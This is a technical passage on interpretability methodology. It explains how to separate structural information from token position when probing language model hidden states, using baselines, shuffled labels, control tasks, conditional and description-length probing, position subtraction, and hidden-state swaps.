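Adding neutral text before a sentence moves all its tokens to later positions without changing the sentence. The "1." that Bondielli and colleagues put in front of their test sentences was a short version of this. A proper version uses a random prefix length for each example, regardless of its label. Suppose subjects are always at position 2 and objects at position 5, so position alone determines the label. With a prefix of 1 to 30 tokens, subjects occupy positions 3 to 32 and objects positions 6 to 35. These ranges mostly overlap, so the best rule based on position in the whole input is right only 55% of the time.

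In LLaMA2-7B, the prefix should include a period so that the first token and the first period both fall inside it. The sentence under study should then have no massive activations. But a prefix doesn't change a word's place within its own sentence. Subjects still come before objects, and the model may track the number of tokens since the last period.

In models with learned position vectors, the position numbers can also be changed without adding text. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can impair the model. When position numbers began at, say, 101, accuracy on BLiMP fell sharply in GPT-2, OPT and BART, though not in RoBERTa. For more than 70% of the sentences, GPT-2's perplexity was best with no shift. If a probe fails after a shift, the model may have processed the sentence badly, so the model's perplexity needs checking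 too. The method is of little use for rotary models, where only the distances between positions matter.

Dropping spike tokens from the probe's training and test data removes the cases where a massive activation reveals the token's position, but the model must process the whole text, including those tokens. Ordinary tokens can still encode their position, especially early in a text, so probing only later tokens also helps. If a label occurs only at spike tokens, as with the first tokens of titles, dropping them leaves no examples of that label, so the researcher has to add a prefix to the text instead.

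Another control is to test the probe at positions or sentence lengths not seen in training. A probe that has memorised a label for each position up to 20 will fail at positions 21 to 40, but one that has learned "earlier nouns are subjects" may still do well because that rule still applies there. The test is much stronger if the link between position and label is missing or reversed at the new positions. A low score is harder to interpret, since hidden states at unfamiliar positions may differ in ways unrelated to the label.

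Testing on new words is a useful additional control. Singh trained probes on sentences about animals and tested them on sentences about vehicles with the same structures. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 61.8%. The accuracy of a network trained directly on the labels fell from 100% to 76.2%, and was only 7.9% for verbs in relative clauses, which suggests that the network had learned to associate particular words with particular roles.

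### The position-only baseline

A position-only baseline is a classifier that receives only the token's position and trains on the same labels as the probe. It measures how much of the probe's score could come from position. The simplest version is a table of the most common training label at each position. A table is better than a linear classifier on the position number, which can't represent a label that applies only in the middle of a sentence. The baseline should also include sentence length and distance from the end. A structural probe needs a baseline that uses the distance between the two words in each pair.

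Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the confound as on the real data, including the same cross-validation. This would also expose the 0% problem described above. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* extends this by testing whether the brain data predict the confounds and whether the confounds predict the label. For a position probe, this means checking whether hidden states predict position and whether position predicts the label.

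A strong baseline can overturn a probing result. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solve hard mathematics problems. In some failed attempts, the model can still reach a correct answer until one step. The researchers found these steps by restarting the model from many points and counting how often it recovered. Because the steps tend to come late, the researchers compared their probes with a rule that predicts a late step from the attempt's length alone. In the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step didn't beat this rule in any of 10 runs. An average of five such probes did beat it, but only under one of two training settings.

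Subhnil and colleagues also decided in advance that a probe's advantage would count only if the probe beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.05 in AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Their probe for whether the final answer was correct reached 0.81 in both models. A baseline that used only features of the written text reached 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe's advantage was real but below the 0.05 threshold.

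The baseline measures only how well position can predict structure, so examining the probe's errors helps show what the probe itself does. Diego-Simón and colleagues, for example, trained a second classifier that used each dependency's length, its depth in the tree and the predictability of its words to predict whether their probe would recover it.

### Shuffling labels within each position

Researchers often compare a probe with copies trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling across the whole dataset also breaks the link between position and label, so a probe that reads only position will easily beat the shuffled copies. To control for position, labels must be shuffled only among tokens at the same position.

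In the example, the early nouns would still include 450 subjects and 50 objects after the shuffle, but which noun has which label would be random. A probe trained on these labels can still reach about 90% by reading position. If the real score is clearly higher, the hidden state contains something about the label that position doesn't explain. With $K$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge\text{real score}\}}{K+1}.$$

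The probe must be retrained for each shuffle. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

This control needs positions where more than one label occurs. If every title token is at position 1 and every other token comes later, the shuffle changes nothing and the shuffled copies score as well as the real probe, so the data can't separate structure from position. The control also doesn't rule out other confounds, such as word identity and sentence length, unless the shuffle keeps those fixed too. Accuracy is fairly insensitive here because position alone is enough to label 90% of the nouns correctly. Average log loss will detect smaller effects because it takes the probe's confidence into account.

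### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control for probes that memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags. A word keeps its random tag wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

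$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes, because the network could have memorised most of the tags. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the real tags.

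Control tasks of this kind are still in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses one for several tasks, including predicting the direction and length of a word's dependency link. Even for that task, the random labels depend on the word.

Such labels can reveal that a probe has memorised words, but not that it relies on position. In the subject–object example, a probe that reads only position scores 90% on the real labels. It scores about 50% on random labels tied to words, because position doesn't predict them. Its selectivity is therefore about 40 points, which looks better than that of the linear part-of-speech probe.

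To test for position, the random labels have to depend on position instead:

$$y_i^{\text{control}}=C(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the position of token $i$, and $C$ assigns one random label to each position. For sentences of up to 20 tokens, the researcher draws 20 labels and uses the same ones for every sentence. High accuracy on this task means that the probe can read exact positions from the hidden state and memorise a label for each.

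Low accuracy on random labels is less reassuring, because those labels can change from one position to the next, while the real task may only require telling early positions from late ones. A linear probe can fail on the random labels and still separate early from late perfectly. A second control should therefore pick a random cut-off and give one label to all positions before it and the other to all positions after it. Both controls show whether the probe can read position, but not whether it used position to predict the real labels.

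Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to selectivity. They argue that a probe estimates how much information a hidden state contains about a label, and that learning the task is the same as extracting that information. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate, so they see no reason to prefer a weak one. They suggest measuring how much information the hidden state adds beyond a chosen control. With word identity as the control, BERT added information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.

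Their argument is sound if the question is whether the hidden state contains the information at all. If the question is whether the information is easy to read, the type of probe still matters. In either case, measuring what the hidden state adds to a control is a better test for position than measuring selectivity.

### Information beyond position

Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced, measures this directly. The researcher trains one probe on a baseline $B$ together with the hidden state $h$, and another on $B$ with zeros in place of $h$. The result is

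$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

If performance is the negative log loss in bits, this estimates

$$H(Y\mid B)-H(Y\mid B,h),$$

the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that the hidden state removes once $B$ is known. Hewitt and colleagues used the word's context-free embedding as $B$. For position, $B$ would be a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position.

In the example, subjects and objects are equally common, so without any information there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. Position predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, which leaves

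$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1=0.469\text{ bits}.$$

If adding the hidden state lowers this to 0.40 bits, the hidden state contributes 0.069 bits beyond position, or about 15% of the uncertainty that position left.

The two hypothetical probes show why this works better than comparing accuracies. The last row of the table uses both each probe's predicted label and the noun's position.

| Measure | Reads position and little else | Reads role and ignores position |
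|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test | 91% | 91% |
| Advantage over the position rule | 1 point | 1 point |
| Accuracy on a counterbalanced test | 55% | 91% |
| Information beyond position | 0.034 bits | 0.226 bits |

Subtracting one probe's score from another's can also hide real information. A hidden state that encodes only what the baseline lacks could score worse than the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case in RoBERTa. Subtraction suggested that the later layers lose information about parts of speech, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word embedding fades, while the rest lasts into deeper layers.

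This can go wrong in a few ways. Snoek and colleagues point out that adding a confound to a classifier's inputs doesn't control for it if researchers look only at the total score, which normally rises. The baseline also has to be as good as possible. If regularisation keeps the weights on $B$ too small, the hidden state will raise the score just by supplying position. Comparing the position-only probe with a plain table of label frequencies will reveal this problem. A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions can also make the probe overfit, which may produce a negative result on the test set.

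Conditional probing doesn't count information in the hidden state that position also provides. Even if a model represents subjects explicitly, that representation adds nothing to the score where position already identifies them. The method also doesn't control for word identity unless $B$ includes it.

Description-length probing takes account of how hard the label is to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ask how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the probe trains on a small block of data, predicts the next block, adds that block to its training data and continues. For $n$ examples with $K$ possible labels, and blocks that end at $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, the total is

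$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A pattern that the probe learns early makes all the later blocks cheaper to send.

Code length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, separates real labels from memorised ones much more clearly than accuracy. On ELMo's first layer, a network scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random tags tied to words, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. Code length doesn't reveal when a probe relies on position, though, because "early nouns are subjects" is a very easy rule to learn. That rule would shorten the code for the 1,000 nouns from 1,000 bits to about 469, plus a little for learning the rule. A probe's code length is therefore informative only when compared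 with the code length obtained from position alone.

### Subtracting position from the hidden state

Another approach is to remove position before training the probe. For each dimension $j$, the researcher computes the average value $\hat m_j(p)$ at each position $p$ and subtracts it:

$$\tilde h_{t,j}=h_{t,j}-\hat m_j(p_t).$$

A common variant fits a straight line to position instead of computing a separate average for each position, but this leaves any curved pattern in place. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar correction for text length in a probe for dubious claims about research methods. The dubious claims tended to be shorter than the plausible ones. Removing the length direction lowered the probe's AUROC on new subject areas from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explained part of the score but left a good deal unexplained.

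The averages must come from the training data only. Snoek and colleagues first removed the effect of brain size using their whole dataset, and performance often fell below chance. In simulated data with no real signal and 1,000 features, accuracy fell to 0% when the confound matched the label perfectly. The correction had made the features almost uncorrelated with the label over the whole dataset, so any accidental correlation in the training part was reversed in the test part. Fitting the correction on the training part alone returned accuracy to 50%.

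Li and colleagues made a related mistake in a pilot with 48 sentences. They fitted a rescaling step on the same sentences they used for evaluation and reached three plausible conclusions, all of which their full study reversed. They retracted the pilot's results.

Even a correctly fitted subtraction can remove structure that is correlated with position. Suppose a dimension averages +1 for subjects and −1 for objects, regardless of position, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe on this dimension is 98% accurate. If 90% of early nouns are subjects and 90% of late nouns are objects, the dimension averages 0.8 for early nouns and −0.8 for late ones. Subtracting these averages leaves early subjects at 0.2 and late objects at −0.2, and the probe's accuracy falls to 69%. Estimating the averages on counterbalanced text avoids this loss, because both averages are then zero.

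Subtraction can also put position into dimensions that didn't contain it. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) tested this by removing the label itself from a set of features, which should leave them unable to predict it. On data about bank customers, the AUROC of a small decision tree instead rose from 0.75 to 0.98. It also reached 0.98 when they shuffled the features first, which destroys any real information. The correction had shifted the values by tiny amounts that depended on the label, and the tree could use those shifts. They had fitted the correction on training data alone, so that precaution doesn't prevent the problem. Their tests used the non-linear models most at risk, and weaker confounds caused fewer problems.

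They found that features with extreme values are one source of such leaks, so massive activations are a particular danger. Suppose the first period of a text has a value of 802 in some dimension, as in LLaMA2-7B, and other tokens are near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If first periods make up 4% of the tokens at position 12 and 5% at position 13, the averages there are about 32 and 40. Subtracting these averages moves the ordinary tokens to about −32 and −40, so the dimension now identifies their position almost perfectly. A non-linear probe could use this, and so could a linear one if the researcher drops the first periods afterwards. Dropping them before computing the averages, or using medians, prevents the problem.

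After any correction, it's worth training the same kind of probe to predict position from the corrected states. If the probe can still do so, the correction hasn't worked. Repeating the whole procedure on shuffled features is a further check, although Hamdan and colleagues built one case where this check missed a leak.

### A protocol for probing extreme dimensions

The steps below test whether massive activations or outlier dimensions carry structural information. They assume a left-to-right model and a label such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

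1. Write down the claim, including whether position counts as part of it, and decide how large an advantage over the baseline will matter.
2. Build matched sentences in which each label is equally common at every token position and with the same words. Make sure that the text before the probed token determines the label. Put a neutral prefix of random length, including a period, in front.
3. Split the data so that matched sentences stay together. Keep some sentence patterns, words and positions for testing only.
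4. Record the hidden states. Using the training data, list the spike tokens, the dimensions with massive activations and the outlier dimensions. Fit any rescaling on the training data as well.
5. Run the position-only baseline. If it beats chance on the test set, fix the data before going further.
6. Train new probes on the extreme dimensions, on all the other dimensions and on random sets of equal size. Do this with and without the spike tokens.
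7. Measure what each set of dimensions adds to position and word identity with conditional probing. Compare the result with labels shuffled within each position.
8. Test the probes on the sentence patterns, words and positions that they haven't seen.
9. Swap the extreme dimensions between two texts at tokens in the same position, and measure what the model predicts next.

The last step is necessary because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Take "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet", and assume that each word is one token. The final word and its position are the same, but the verb should be "is" after one and "are" after the other. At a middle layer, copy only the extreme dimensions at "cabinet" from the plural text into the singular one. If $m$ is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "are" and "is", the share of the effect that these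 dimensions carry is roughly

$$E=\frac{m_{\text{extreme}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}}-m_{\text{none}}},$$

where the subscripts say which dimensions were copied. If $m$ is −2 with no swap, +2 with a full swap and −1.9 with the extreme dimensions alone, $E$ is 2.5%. When the full swap itself has little effect, the ratio is meaningless, and the researcher should try another layer or token.

The swap has its own controls. Copying the same dimensions from another singular sentence should change little, and copying random dimensions with a similar amount of variation shows how much change to expect by chance. Copying everything except the extreme dimensions tests whether the other dimensions are enough to produce the effect. Unlike Chen and Chin's verb swap, this swap keeps the word and its position fixed.

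In a hidden-state swap, either both tokens must be spike tokens or neither can be. Otherwise the swap adds or removes a massive activation, and RMSNorm then rescales all the other dimensions. The first token can't be used to test massive activations this way, because if two texts begin with the same token, its hidden state is identical in both and the swap changes nothing. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period is a better choice, with the prefix omitted so that the period comes after the words under study.
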